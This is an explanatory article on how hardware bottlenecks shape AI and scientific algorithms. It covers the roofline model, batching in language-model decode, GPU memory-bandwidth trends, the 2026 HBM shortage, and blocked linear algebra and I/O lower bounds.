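# How shifts in hardware bottlenecks decide which AI algorithms win

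## What is a hardware bottleneck, and how can it be calculated?

A hardware bottleneck is the part of a computer that takes longest to finish its share of a program's work, and so sets how long the program takes. In chips that run artificial intelligence (AI), this may be the arithmetic units, the memory, a specialised unit inside the chip or the links to other chips. Speeding up any other part changes little. The bottleneck can differ between chips and between programs, even for programs that do the same task, so hardware design affects which AI algorithms are worth using.

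Most AI systems today are neural networks, which consist largely of weights. These are numbers that training adjusts and that the chip multiplies by the network's input. A large language model may have 70 billion of them. For each token (a word or piece of a word) it processes, the model needs about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight, one multiplication and one addition. Engineers measure a chip's arithmetic speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). But the chip has to fetch each weight from memory before multiplying it, and the fetching often takes longer than the arithmetic.

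### The parts of an AI chip

NVIDIA's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) announced in 2022, is the example here. It contains 132 processors, each with four matrix units and 128 general arithmetic units (NVIDIA, 2022). The matrix units, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores, only multiply small matrices. Together they reach about 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, while the general units reach 67 trillion on 32-bit numbers. NVIDIA's product page lists 1,979 trillion for the matrix units, but that figure holds only when half the weights are zeros in a fixed pattern, so engineers usually halve it.

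Each processor has 256 kilobytes of fast memory, and all of them share a 50-megabyte cache. The main memory is 80 gigabytes (GB) of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies beside the GPU die and delivers 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s). A model with 70 billion weights takes up 70 GB even at one byte per weight, far more than the cache can hold, so the chip has to read the weights from HBM again on every pass. NVLink connects the chip to other GPUs at 450 GB/s in each direction. Google's own AI chip, the TPU, has much the same parts in a different layout, as Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe in How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs* (2025).

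Memory is slower than arithmetic for physical reasons. Arithmetic units fill the area of a chip, while the wires to memory leave along its edge, so doubling the length of the chip's sides makes room for four times as many arithmetic units but only twice as many wires. Energy also limits memory access. *Hardware*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, cites measurements on an older manufacturing process in which one 64-bit read from off-chip memory used about as much energy as 500 multiplications.

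### Training, prefill and decode

AI chips do two kinds of work. In training, the chip runs text through the model, compares the model's predictions with the real text and adjusts the weights. This takes about six FLOP per weight per token. The chip processes many tokens at once. If 128 GPUs share a batch of 512 texts of 4,096 tokens each, each GPU processes more than 16,000 tokens.

Running a trained model has two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill, the chip processes the user's whole prompt at once. For each token, it stores intermediate results, called keys and values, in the KV cache. Attention, the mechanism that relates a token to earlier ones, reads them again later. In decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time, since each new token depends on the one before. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026)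 write that prefill resembles training, while decode differs sharply from both. They add that no GPU or TPU had yet been designed solely for running language models.

### The roofline model

Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2009), in *Roofline*, proposed a simple way to find out which limit applies. It needs two facts about the machine, its peak FLOP/s and its memory bandwidth (the bytes per second that can move between the chip and its main memory). It needs one fact about the program, its arithmetic intensity, meaning the number of FLOP it performs for each byte that moves to or from memory. The rule is:

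attainable FLOP/s = min(peak FLOP/s, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

The second term follows from the units. If memory delivers 3.35 trillion bytes per second and the program performs 10 FLOP on each byte, the program cannot exceed 33.5 trillion FLOP/s, however many arithmetic units the chip has.

The roofline model is named for the shape of its graph, which plots attainable speed against arithmetic intensity, both on logarithmic scales. The line rises at 45 degrees, with speed doubling whenever intensity doubles, until it reaches the chip's peak FLOP/s and becomes flat. The corner is at the balance point, which is peak FLOP/s divided by memory bandwidth. Programs to the left of the corner are memory-bound and gain from faster memory, while those to the right are compute-bound and gain from faster arithmetic. For the H100 at 16 bits, the balance point is 989 trillion FLOP/s divided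 by 3.35 trillion bytes per second, or about 295 FLOP per byte.

Williams and colleagues illustrated the corner with two AMD processors. The newer one had slightly more than four times the peak arithmetic speed of the older but the same memory bandwidth, so the balance point rose from 1.0 to 4.4 FLOP per byte. A program with an intensity of 1 could therefore gain nothing from the new arithmetic units. They also drew lines under the roof, called ceilings, to show the speed a program reaches without a particular optimisation. They then tuned four scientific programs on four machines, and all 16 results fell between the ceilings the model gave. The programs' intensities ranged from 0.25 to 1.64 FLOP per byte, well below the balance points of two of the machines.

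### Why a larger batch raises intensity

Matrix products make up nearly all the arithmetic in a language model. Austin and colleagues derive their intensity in How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*. Suppose the chip processes *B* tokens together. Each token enters a layer as a list of *D* numbers, and the layer multiplies it by a *D* × *F* matrix of weights to produce *F* new numbers. This takes 2*BDF* FLOP. At two bytes per number, the chip reads 2*BD* bytes of input and 2*DF* bytes of weights, and it writes 2*BF* bytes of output. Hence:

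intensity = 2*BDF* / (2*BD* + 2*DF* + 2*BF*) = *BDF* / (*BD* + *DF* + *BF*)

With one token (*B* = 1), the operation is a matrix-vector product. The weights account for nearly all the bytes, and each two-byte weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the intensity is about 1 FLOP per byte. With more tokens, the chip still reads each weight once but uses it *B* times, so the intensity is roughly *B* FLOPs per byte as long as *B* is much smaller than *D* and *F*.

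A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights occupies 70 GB. A single H100 reads memory at 3.35 TB/s, so reading all the weights takes about 21 milliseconds (ms). Computing one token takes 140 billion FLOP. At 8 bits, the matrix units run at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, twice their 16-bit speed, so the arithmetic takes 0.07 ms. During decode for a single user, the matrix units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time. The table below shows how the times change when several tokens share each read. It counts only the weights and assumes that reading and arithmetic overlap perfectly.

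| Tokens sharing each read | Reading the weights | Arithmetic | Limit | Tokens per second, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 ms | 0.07 ms | memory | 48 |
| 32 | 21 ms | 2.3 ms | memory | 1,530 |
| 295 | 21 ms | 21 ms | both | 14,100 |
| 1,024 | 21 ms | 72 ms | arithmetic | 14,100 |

Adding tokens to a batch takes no extra time up to about 295 tokens. Beyond that, the chip is compute-bound, and a larger batch only makes every request take longer. This threshold is approximate because it ignores the bandwidth used by inputs and outputs. The full formula gives about 318 tokens for an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix, and the threshold is higher for smaller matrices.

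An 8-bit model's threshold equals the 16-bit balance point because two effects cancel. Halving the size of each weight doubles the intensity, to 2*B*, but 8-bit arithmetic also doubles the chip's peak, which moves the balance point to about 591 FLOP per byte. If the chip instead stores weights in 8 bits and computes in 16, only the intensity doubles, and about 148 tokens suffice. *RooflineBench* (Bi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that decoding one sequence has an intensity of 2 divided by the number of bytes per weight.

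The last row of the table also describes prefill, since the tokens that share a read of the weights can come from one text or many. Processing a 1,024-token prompt takes about 72 ms, plus about 2% for the attention arithmetic. Generating a 1,024-token answer for one user takes more than 21 seconds, because the weights have to be read 1,024 times. Batching many users together closes most of this gap, but they can't share reads of the KV cache because each sequence has its own.

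### Links between chips and units inside them

The same calculation works for any path that data takes. An H100 can perform about 2,200 FLOP at 16 bits in the time it takes to send one byte over its NVLink connection, so the link's balance point is more than seven times the memory's. In an example from How To Scale Your Model, two chips split one matrix product along the dimension *D*. Each chip performs *BDF* FLOP and then sends the other its partial sums, which take up 2*BF* bytes, so the intensity is *D*/2. On two H100s, arithmetic is the bottleneck only if *D* exceeds about 4,400. The batch size *B* doesn't affect this threshold, because extra tokens increase arithmetic and traffic in equal proportion.

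In a common way of training on several GPUs, each GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the text. It then exchanges about four bytes per weight with the others to keep the copies identical. The arithmetic takes six FLOP per weight per token, so on H100s the exchange takes less time than the arithmetic once each GPU has about 1,500 tokens per step, whatever the size of the model.

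Operations that cannot use the chip's matrix units have a lower peak speed. The H100's general units peak at about a fifteenth of the matrix units' speed, and their balance point is only 20 FLOP per byte. Attention needs both kinds of unit, because it multiplies matrices and also computes an exponential for every pair of tokens. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) reports clock cycle counts for one block of this work on Blackwell, the NVIDIA generation after the H100's. The matrix products take 2,048 cycles, the exponentials also take 2,048, and the traffic through on-chip memory takes 1,536. The count does not include main memory traffic. The exponentials lengthen the calculation unless they run at the same time as the matrix products.

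A small change can move the bottleneck from one part of the chip to another. In the backward pass, the part of training that works out how to change the weights, on-chip memory traffic takes 2,688 cycles and the matrix units take 2,560, so memory traffic is the bottleneck. Storing one set of intermediate sums in 16 bits instead of 32 cuts the traffic to 2,432 cycles, and the matrix units become the bottleneck again. Chip designers can also change the balance by speeding up one type of unit. NVIDIA doubled the speed of the exponential units for key attention instructions in Blackwell Ultra, the next version of the chip, according to *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs* (2026).

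### What the model leaves out

The formula leaves out memory capacity, the number of bytes the memory can hold, but capacity is the first limit an operator would meet in the example. The weights leave only 10 GB of the H100's memory free. *How fast can an LLM go?* works through a similar 70-billion-parameter model, in which the KV cache of a 1,536-token sequence takes up about 250 MB. At most 40 such sequences would fit, so decode on this one chip could never reach the 295 tokens needed to keep the arithmetic units busy. The operator has to add chips, and the links between them then matter too.

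Latency, the delay before the first byte arrives, is also missing. Bandwidth describes a steady flow, and a small transfer may finish before the flow is steady. Williams and colleagues replied that latency does appear in their graph, as a lower ceiling for programs that don't request data early enough. That answer works for main memory but is less convincing for decode across many chips, where Ma and Patterson argue that messages are so small and frequent that link latency matters more than bandwidth.

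Taking the longer of the two times assumes that reading and arithmetic overlap perfectly. If they don't overlap at all, the true time is the sum of the two, which is at most twice the estimate. Peak figures are also optimistic. H100s usually reach 80–85% of their stated FLOP/s, and some operations reach much less. *Mechanistic Critics for Sample-Efficient NPU Design-Space Exploration* (He, Xue and colleagues, 2026), which uses a roofline model to search for better chip designs, found that raw peaks misidentify the bottleneck for operations near the balance point. It corrects for this by learning from simulations what share of each peak a given type of operation reaches.

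Software overhead can matter more than any of these. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed single-user decode of a 7-billion-parameter model on several GPUs and compared the results with the time that memory bandwidth alone would allow. The L4, a cheap chip with slow memory, achieved 81% of its peak bandwidth, but the H100 only 27%. Chen blames the time the host processor spends launching each small piece of work, which does not shrink when memory gets faster. Removing most of that delay made the H100 1.26 times as fast and the L4 only 1.03 times, which partly supports this explanation. But the H100 still reached only about a third of its peak bandwidth, so most of the gap must have other causes. Commercial serving software already avoids much of this overhead, yet in the benchmarks that *How fast can an LLM go?* compares with its own estimates, most systems reached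 only 20–50% of the calculated limit.

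## How has the balance between arithmetic and data movement changed?

Computer architects warned that memory was falling behind processors long before anyone built chips for AI. In 1995 William Wulf and Sally McKee gave the problem its usual name, the "memory wall". They started from the average time a processor waits for data. A fraction *p* of its requests find the data in the cache, and the rest have to go to main memory:

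average access time = *p* × cache time + (1 − *p*) × memory time

If one instruction in five needs data from memory, memory alone sets the running time once the average access takes longer than executing five instructions. Suppose the cache returns data in one clock cycle and holds 99% of the data the program requests. The program then reaches this point when main memory takes about 400 cycles. Beyond that point, a faster processor doesn't speed up the program, because its cycles are shorter and the same memory delay spans more of them. Wulf and McKee added that processors and memory were both improving exponentially but at different rates, so the gap between them also grows exponentially.

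Their argument was about latency. GPUs hide much of it by switching between thousands of small tasks, so memory bandwidth limits them more often. John Ousterhout had warned in 1990 that bandwidth was also failing to keep up with processor speed.

In *AI and Memory Wall*, Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between arithmetic speed and bandwidth in server hardware, starting from the machines of the late 1990s. Over 20 years, peak FLOP/s grew 60,000 times (3.0 times every two years), the bandwidth of DRAM, the standard type of main memory, grew 100 times (1.6 times every two years), and the bandwidth of links between chips grew 30 times (1.4 times every two years). To run at peak speed, a processor at the end of the period had to perform about 600 times as much arithmetic on each byte from memory as one at the start, and 2,000 times as much on each byte from another chip.

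They also showed the effect by comparing two language models, BERT-Base and GPT-2, which are nearly the same size and need about the same number of FLOP. BERT-Base processes a whole text at once, while GPT-2 generates one token at a time. GPT-2 took much longer on an Intel processor with a batch size of 1.

The 20-year trend combines several changes. Chip designers added matrix units and moved AI arithmetic from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, which Gholami and colleagues credit with more than a tenfold gain in speed. Such changes raise peak FLOP/s without requiring faster memory. Comparing chips at a single number format leaves out the effect of smaller numbers.

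### Balance points of six NVIDIA GPUs

The table below uses NVIDIA's published specifications, excluding the doubled speeds for weights that are half zeros. The B200's speeds come from CUDO Compute's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, except the 16-bit speed, which is taken as half the 8-bit speed. Rubin's speeds come from NVIDIA's current product page. The last column uses the smallest floating-point format that each chip's matrix units support.

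| GPU | First shipped | 16-bit arithmetic (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 16-bit balance point (FLOP per byte) | Balance point in smallest format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 0.9 | 139 | 139 (16-bit) |
| A100, 80 GB | 2020 | 312 | 2.04 | 153 | 153 (16-bit) |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 3.35 | 295 | 591 (8-bit) |
| H200 | 2024 | 989 | 4.8 | 206 | 412 (8-bit) |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,500 | 8.0 | 312 | 1,250 (4-bit) |
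| Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 19.2 | 208 | 1,823 (4-bit) |

At 16 bits, the balance point doubled between the V100 and the H100 and has shown no clear trend since. The B200 has 2.5 times the H100's arithmetic speed and 2.4 times its bandwidth. (NVIDIA also sells a slower B200, with a balance point of about 281.) For the B200, NVIDIA joined two dies in one package, which made room for eight stacks of HBM instead of the H100's five, and each stack is about 1.5 times as fast. Rubin's balance point is lower than the H100's.

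Faster memory can also lower the balance point without a new processor. The H200 is essentially an H100 with faster HBM, which cut the balance point by 30%. The first A100s had 40 GB of slower memory, so their balance point was about 201, higher than that of the 80 GB version in the table.

Arithmetic has recently grown faster than memory bandwidth, mostly because chips have added smaller number formats. From the V100 to Rubin, 16-bit arithmetic grew about 2.2 times every two years and memory bandwidth about 2.0 times. Measured in each chip's smallest format, arithmetic grew 3.5 times every two years.

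Storing numbers in fewer bits also reduces the traffic, so a fairer measure for decode is how many tokens must share each read of the weights to keep the matrix units busy. This is the balance point times the bytes per weight, divided by two. It is 139 tokens for the V100, 295 for the H100, 312 for the B200 and 456 for Rubin, if the model still works well with 4-bit weights and arithmetic. This number has roughly tripled in nine years. At the rates Gholami and colleagues found, it would have grown about 17-fold.

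In 64-bit arithmetic, which much scientific software needs, the trend has reversed. Ma and Patterson calculated that NVIDIA's 64-bit speed grew 80-fold from 2012 to 2022 while bandwidth grew 17-fold, and they expected the gap to keep growing. But the H100's matrix units reach 67 trillion FLOP/s at 64 bits, and NVIDIA lists only 33 trillion for Rubin. The 64-bit balance point has dropped from 20 to less than 2 because NVIDIA used the chip space for other things.

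Bandwidth between chips has fallen further behind arithmetic than memory bandwidth has. In the time it takes to send one byte over NVLink, a V100 can perform about 830 FLOP at 16 bits, an H100 about 2,200 and Rubin about 2,700. Inside the chip, the matrix units have also sped up more than the units that compute exponentials.

### Why memory is hard to improve

HBM has high bandwidth because each stack has over a thousand data pins. A stack's bandwidth is the number of pins multiplied by the speed of each. The first generation, in 2013, had 1,024 pins at 1 gigabit per second, or 128 GB/s per stack. Manufacturers had raised the pin speed to 9.8 gigabits per second by 2023, with HBM3E. HBM4, introduced in 2026, doubles the number of pins to 2,048 but sets a lower standard speed of 8 gigabits per second, for about 2 TB/s, according to figures collected by Ma and Patterson.

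All these pins need wires too fine for an ordinary circuit board, so the processor and the memory stacks sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon that carries the connections. This method is called advanced packaging. Within each stack, vertical wires run through up to 16 memory dies. Manufacturing gets harder as stacks grow taller and dies grow denser.

Rubin's specifications show how uncertain the results can be. According to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, NVIDIA first advertised 13 TB/s of memory bandwidth, then raised the target to 22 TB/s to catch up with a rival AMD chip. Reaching 22 TB/s with eight stacks requires about 10.7 gigabits per second from every pin, a third above the HBM4 standard. SemiAnalysis reported that suppliers were struggling and expected early chips to reach about 20 TB/s. The Hungarian magazine PCWPlus reported in *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos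 sávszélességi adatait* that NVIDIA lowered the official figure to 19.2 TB/s in autumn 2026 and left the arithmetic speed unchanged. The cut raised the 16-bit balance point from 182 to 208. At the original 13 TB/s, it would have been 308.

Memory capacity is growing more slowly too. DRAM dies of 8 gigabits came out in 2014, and Ma and Patterson expect quadrupling that capacity to take more than ten years. Earlier fourfold increases took three to six years. Makers can stack more dies to compensate, but this raises the cost.

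HBM also uses more silicon than ordinary memory. An HBM4 die has 256 banks, sections that can work in parallel, while a die of DDR5, the usual memory in PCs and servers, has 32, and the extra wiring takes up space. Raghu Sreeramaneni, who designs HBM at the memory manufacturer Micron, told the Hot Chips conference in August 2026 that HBM needs about three times the wafer area of DDR5 for the same capacity, and that the ratio is getting worse. Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation* also reports Micron's estimate that computing performance roughly triples every two years, while HBM bandwidth less than doubles. Micron sells memory, so it benefits if customers see memory as the scarce part, but its growth rates are close to those in the table above, as long as each chip uses its smallest number format.

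### Bandwidth per chip, per dollar and in total

Between 2023 and 2025, the price of HBM rose by 35%, both per gigabyte of capacity and per GB/s of bandwidth. From 2022 to 2025, the price of DDR4, the generation of ordinary memory before DDR5, fell by 46% per gigabyte and 55% per GB/s. Ma and Patterson report both trends and expect them to resume after the price surge of 2026.

Memory is now the most expensive part of an AI chip. The research group Epoch AI estimated that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from 52% of what NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon spent on chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. The share of the logic dies, which do the arithmetic, stayed at 13–14%. Epoch's widest ranges for HBM's share, 42–62% and 54–73%, overlap, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The share rose partly because of higher prices and partly because newer chips carry more memory, with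 288 GB in NVIDIA's B300 compared with 141 GB in the H200.

Buyers pay for a whole chip, however, and bandwidth per dollar of chip price has improved. Epoch AI put the H100's price at $26,000 in 2025. It also compared chips by arithmetic per dollar, measuring arithmetic as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The GB200, a B200 sold with a companion processor, offered 1.76 times the H100's arithmetic per dollar. It has about 2.5 times the H100's arithmetic, so its price must have been about 1.4 times as high, or about $37,000. With 2.4 times the bandwidth, it offered about 1.7 times as much bandwidth per dollar.

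The same calculation for the GB300, its successor, gives a price of about $42,000. This chip has faster 4-bit arithmetic and more memory capacity but the same bandwidth. Arithmetic per dollar therefore rose to 2.33 times the H100's, while bandwidth per dollar fell to about 1.5 times. Epoch treats the H200 as costing the same as an H100, and at that price it would have offered nearly as much bandwidth per dollar as the GB300. These figures are rough because prices vary between customers and Epoch infers many of them from press reports and company statements.

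The world's total AI memory bandwidth has grown much faster than the bandwidth of individual chips. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million TB/s, about as much as 21 million H100s, and that this total has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year, with a range of 4.0 to 4.5. Bandwidth per chip grew by a factor of only about 1.4 a year between the V100 and Rubin, so most of the increase must come from the number of chips. The total counts all chips shipped, some of which may never be used.

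This total is a rough guide to how many users the world's AI chips can serve. It is little help in judging which algorithms suit a chip, because buying more chips adds arithmetic and bandwidth in the same proportion, so an algorithm that is memory-bound on one H100 is usually memory-bound on a thousand.

### The memory shortage of 2026

The bottleneck in AI chip production has also changed. In late 2024 and early 2025 it was advanced packaging, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, and HBM became the bottleneck. The four American chip designers used nearly all the HBM made in the second half of 2025, but only about 11% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips, so they could get more of that capacity by outbidding phone and PC makers.

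Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make both HBM and ordinary DRAM. Each gigabyte of HBM takes up wafer area that could otherwise hold about three gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. Contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose by 90–95% in the first quarter of 2026, 58–63% in the second and 13–18% in the third, to about three and a half times their level at the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware attributes the slower rise in the third quarter to electronics makers reaching the limit of what they could pass on to customers, rather than to any improvement in supply.

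The shortage may already be affecting chip design. NVIDIA has tested versions of Rubin Ultra, a planned successor to Rubin, with as little as 192 GB of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*. That is a third less than Rubin has.

Industry forecasts of when the memory shortage will end differ widely. *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that Intel's chief executive saw no relief until 2028. The head of SK Hynix warned of the worst shortage in the industry's history and expected demand to exceed supply in 2030 even with new factories. Both companies have a commercial interest in the question, and SK Hynix profits directly from high prices.

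Memory shortages have long tended to end in gluts, because manufacturers all respond to high prices by building factories that open years later. In *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, a CSIS analysis from September, Howell (2026) names overcapacity as a risk of the current boom. Wang (2026) reports in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* that investors have begun to worry about this too. The market research firm Counterpoint Research forecasts that DRAM capacity will grow by 50% between 2026 and 2028. Whether that is too much depends mainly on how fast companies keep building data centres.

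A glut would make memory cheaper, so chip designers could afford more of it per chip. It would improve bandwidth less, because cheaper dies don't make the pins faster or leave room for more stacks beside the processor. Meanwhile, Epoch expects advanced logic capacity to become a more serious constraint over the next few years, as Rubin and other new AI chips move to a more advanced manufacturing process.

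## What did earlier bottleneck shifts do to algorithms in scientific computing?

Programmers of scientific software ran into the memory wall decades before AI developers did. The best-documented case is software for solving large systems of linear equations, which engineers need to calculate the stresses in a bridge, for example.

### From columns to blocks

In the second half of the 1970s, the fastest computers were vector machines such as the Cray-1, which applied one instruction to a long run of numbers. *Reinventing High Performance Computing* (Reed, Gannon and Dongarra, 2022) puts the advantage of these machines over conventional computers at a factor of ten or more. LINPACK, a linear algebra library from the same period, suited them well. It solves equations by Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time. For each unknown, LINPACK subtracts a multiple of one matrix column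 from every later column. The library is written in Fortran, which stores each column in consecutive memory locations, so each subtraction operates on one long run of numbers.

Cheap microprocessors, which had a small, fast cache in front of a much slower main memory, later displaced most vector machines. A large matrix doesn't fit in the cache, so for every unknown, LINPACK has to fetch nearly all the remaining columns from main memory again, and it performs only two FLOP on each number it changes. According to Netlib, the online archive that distributes these libraries, LINPACK spent too much of its time moving data on such machines.

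LAPACK, released in 1992, reorganised Gaussian elimination into blocks. It might eliminate 64 unknowns using only their 64 columns, then apply all the postponed subtractions to the rest of the matrix at once, as a matrix product. This way, it reads the rest of the matrix from memory once instead of 64 times. The number of FLOP stays about the same, and the solution differs only in rounding.

Both libraries call the Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms (BLAS) for their inner loops. The BLAS is a standard set of routines that computer makers tune for each machine. The routines are grouped into three levels, which differ in arithmetic intensity. In the table, *n* is the length of a vector or the side of a square matrix, and each number takes eight bytes.

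| BLAS level | Example | FLOP | Numbers moved, at least | FLOP per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: vector with vector | Add a multiple of one column to another | 2*n* | 3*n* | 0.08 |
| 2: matrix with vector | Multiply a matrix by a vector | 2*n*² | about *n*² | 0.25 |
| 3: matrix with matrix | Multiply two matrices | 2*n*³ | 3*n*² | *n*/12 |

LINPACK uses level 1 BLAS routines, while LAPACK mostly uses level 3. Larger vectors and matrices don't raise the arithmetic intensity of levels 1 and 2, because each operation uses most of its numbers only once. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices uses each number *n* times, so with *n* = 1,000 it can reach 83 FLOP per byte. LAPACK has also lasted because it leaves these operations to the BLAS, so a new machine needs new BLAS routines but LAPACK itself can stay largely unchanged. Decoding a language model for one user consists mostly of level 2 operations,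 and batching turns them into level 3.

### How much traffic blocks save

The figure of *n*/12 assumes that the program transfers each matrix only once, which is impossible if the matrices are too big for the cache. Suppose the cache holds *M* numbers, far fewer than one matrix contains. The simplest program computes each entry of the product *C* = *AB* by multiplying a row of *A* by a column of *B*, so it reads 2*n* numbers per entry. *C* has *n*² entries, so the program reads 2*n*³ numbers, one for every FLOP.

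A better program divides *C* into square blocks of side *b* and finishes one block before starting the next. It keeps the block in fast memory and reads *b* numbers from a column of *A* and *b* from a row of *B*. It multiplies every number from *A* by every number from *B* and adds the *b*² results to the block. After *n* such rounds, the block is complete and the program has read 2*bn* numbers. There are (*n*/*b*)² blocks, so the total is:

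(*n*/*b*)² × 2*bn* = 2*n*³/*b*

The block can fill almost the whole of the fast memory, so *b* can be nearly √*M*, and the total is about 2*n*³/√*M*.

With *n* = 10,000 and a fast memory that holds one million numbers (8 megabytes), the simple program reads 16 terabytes and the blocked one reads 16 gigabytes. At the H100's memory bandwidth, these reads take 4.8 seconds and 4.8 milliseconds respectively. The 64-bit arithmetic takes 30 milliseconds in both programs, so blocking turns a memory-bound program into a compute-bound one. FlashAttention, a widely used way of computing attention in language models, descends from this idea.

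In 1981 Jia-Wei Hong and Hsiang-Tsung Kung proved that no reordering can do fundamentally better, because any program that performs the ordinary *n*³ multiplications must move at least on the order of *n*³/√*M* numbers. They described the problem as a pebble game, which *Spectral Lower Bounds on the I/O Complexity of Computation Graphs* (Jain and Zaharia, 2019) summarises. A red pebble marks a value in fast memory, and a blue pebble marks a value in slow memory. The player has few red pebbles, and placing a red pebble on a value that already has a blue one, or the reverse, counts as one transfer.

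Smith, Lowery and colleagues (2017), in *A Tight I/O Lower Bound for Matrix Multiplication*, found the exact leading term, 2*n*³/√*M*, so the blocked program above is essentially optimal. Their argument divides a program's run into segments of 2*M* reads:

1. During one segment, the processor can use at most 3*M* numbers: the *M* already in fast memory and the 2*M* it reads.
2. By a geometric inequality, the number of multiplications it can perform with them is at most the square root of (numbers from *A* × numbers from *B* × numbers from *C*). This is largest when each matrix supplies *M* numbers, which gives *M*^(3/2).
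3. The *n*³ multiplications therefore need at least *n*³/*M*^(3/2) segments. At 2*M* reads each, that makes 2*n*³/√*M* reads, apart from a small correction for the last segment.

A large matrix product therefore performs at most about √*M* FLOP per number moved. If a chip's balance point doubles, its fast memory may have to grow fourfold to keep such products compute-bound. The bound doesn't cover methods that use fewer than *n*³ multiplications, such as Strassen's algorithm, which have separate bounds.

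### Extra arithmetic in place of data movement

Similar limits apply to links between processors. *Red-blue pebbling revisited* (2019) cites a proof by Irony and colleagues that when *p* processors each have memory for *M* numbers, each processor must communicate at least *n*³/(2√2 *p*√*M*) − *M* numbers. More memory lowers this limit, so a processor that stores extra copies of the data may be able to communicate less. *Deinsum* (2022) notes that researchers have used bounds like this to derive communication-avoiding algorithms.

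Some of these algorithms repeat arithmetic to move less data. A simulation of heat spreading along a metal rod, for example, updates the temperature at each point from the temperatures of that point and its two neighbours. If the cache holds a section of about 1,000 points, the ordinary program reads and writes every point at every time step, so it makes about 20,000 transfers per section over ten steps.

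A communication-avoiding program reads ten extra points at each end and advances the section by ten steps before writing it back. At each step, the outermost extra points drop out because they lack a neighbour, but the 1,000 points in the middle stay correct. The number of transfers falls to 2,020, but the program performs 90 updates beyond the necessary 10,000 because the neighbouring sections compute those points too. If the sections are on different computers, the same method replaces ten messages with one. In three dimensions, the border is a larger share of each section, so there is more extra work.

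*Technology trends in computing hardware and their impacts on high-performance scientific computing* (Hanindhito, Fathi and colleagues, 2025) links such methods to the shortage of pins for moving data on and off a chip.

### Supercomputers on two benchmarks

The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by High Performance Linpack (HPL), a benchmark that solves a dense system of equations, mostly through matrix products. The organisers also publish results for High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG), which solves a sparse system (nearly all matrix entries are zero) by improving a guess step by step. Each step includes matrix-vector products, so its intensity is close to that of BLAS level 2. The scores below come from TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), in petaflop/s (10¹⁵ FLOP/s). The ten highest HPL systems did not change between June and November 2026.

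| Supercomputer | HPL | HPCG | HPCG as a share of HPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, China | 2,198 | 22.0 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan, United States | 1,809 | 17.4 | 1.0% |
| Fugaku, Japan | 442 | 16.0 | 3.6% |
| Alps, Switzerland | 435 | 3.7 | 0.8% |
| CHIE-4, Japan | 135 | 3.8 | 2.8% |

LineShine achieves 80% of its theoretical peak on HPL but 0.8% on HPCG. El Capitan is four times as fast as Fugaku on HPL but only 9% faster on HPCG. CHIE-4 has less than a third of Alps's HPL score but is slightly ahead on HPCG, partly because its NVIDIA B200 GPUs have a 64-bit balance point of about 5 FLOP per byte, while Alps's GPUs, from the H100's generation, have one closer to 20. Much of Alps's arithmetic capacity is therefore idle when it runs HPCG.

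The conjugate gradient method can be a good choice despite its low FLOP/s score. For a sparse system with a million unknowns and 27 non-zero entries per row, 1,000 steps need roughly 50 billion FLOP for the matrix products. Dense elimination would need about 10 million times as many, so the sparse method finishes far sooner even if it runs at a hundredth of the FLOP/s. Hardware can decide between algorithms that need similar amounts of arithmetic, but it rarely makes up for a difference this large.

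### 64-bit arithmetic on AI chips

The latest shift is in the opposite direction, with 64-bit arithmetic on AI chips now falling behind memory bandwidth. NVIDIA's B200 performs 37 trillion FLOP/s at 64 bits, while its successor, the B300, performs only 1.2 trillion, according to *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura, 2026).

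Newer AI chips can turn memory-bound scientific programs into compute-bound ones. *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, 2026) measured 131 pieces of scientific code from 11 applications and benchmarks on a recent AMD chip and found that most were memory-bound. The paper calculated that about 50 of the 131 would become compute-bound on NVIDIA's Rubin and about 100 on AMD's MI455X, which has a 64-bit balance point of only 0.21 FLOP per byte.

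One response is iterative refinement, which James Wilkinson used in the 1940s. The program solves the equations in low precision, which takes on the order of *n*³ operations. It then calculates in 64 bits how far the solution is from satisfying the equations, reuses the low-precision result to solve for a correction, and repeats. Each correction takes only on the order of *n*² operations. The method fails if the equations are so sensitive to small errors that the corrections don't shrink.

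The HPL-MxP benchmark measures this approach on a well-behaved matrix. El Capitan reaches 16,700 petaflop/s, 9.2 times its HPL score, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer*. This result is 960 times its HPCG score. LineShine, which has no GPUs, reaches only 3.6 times its HPL score and drops to fourth place.

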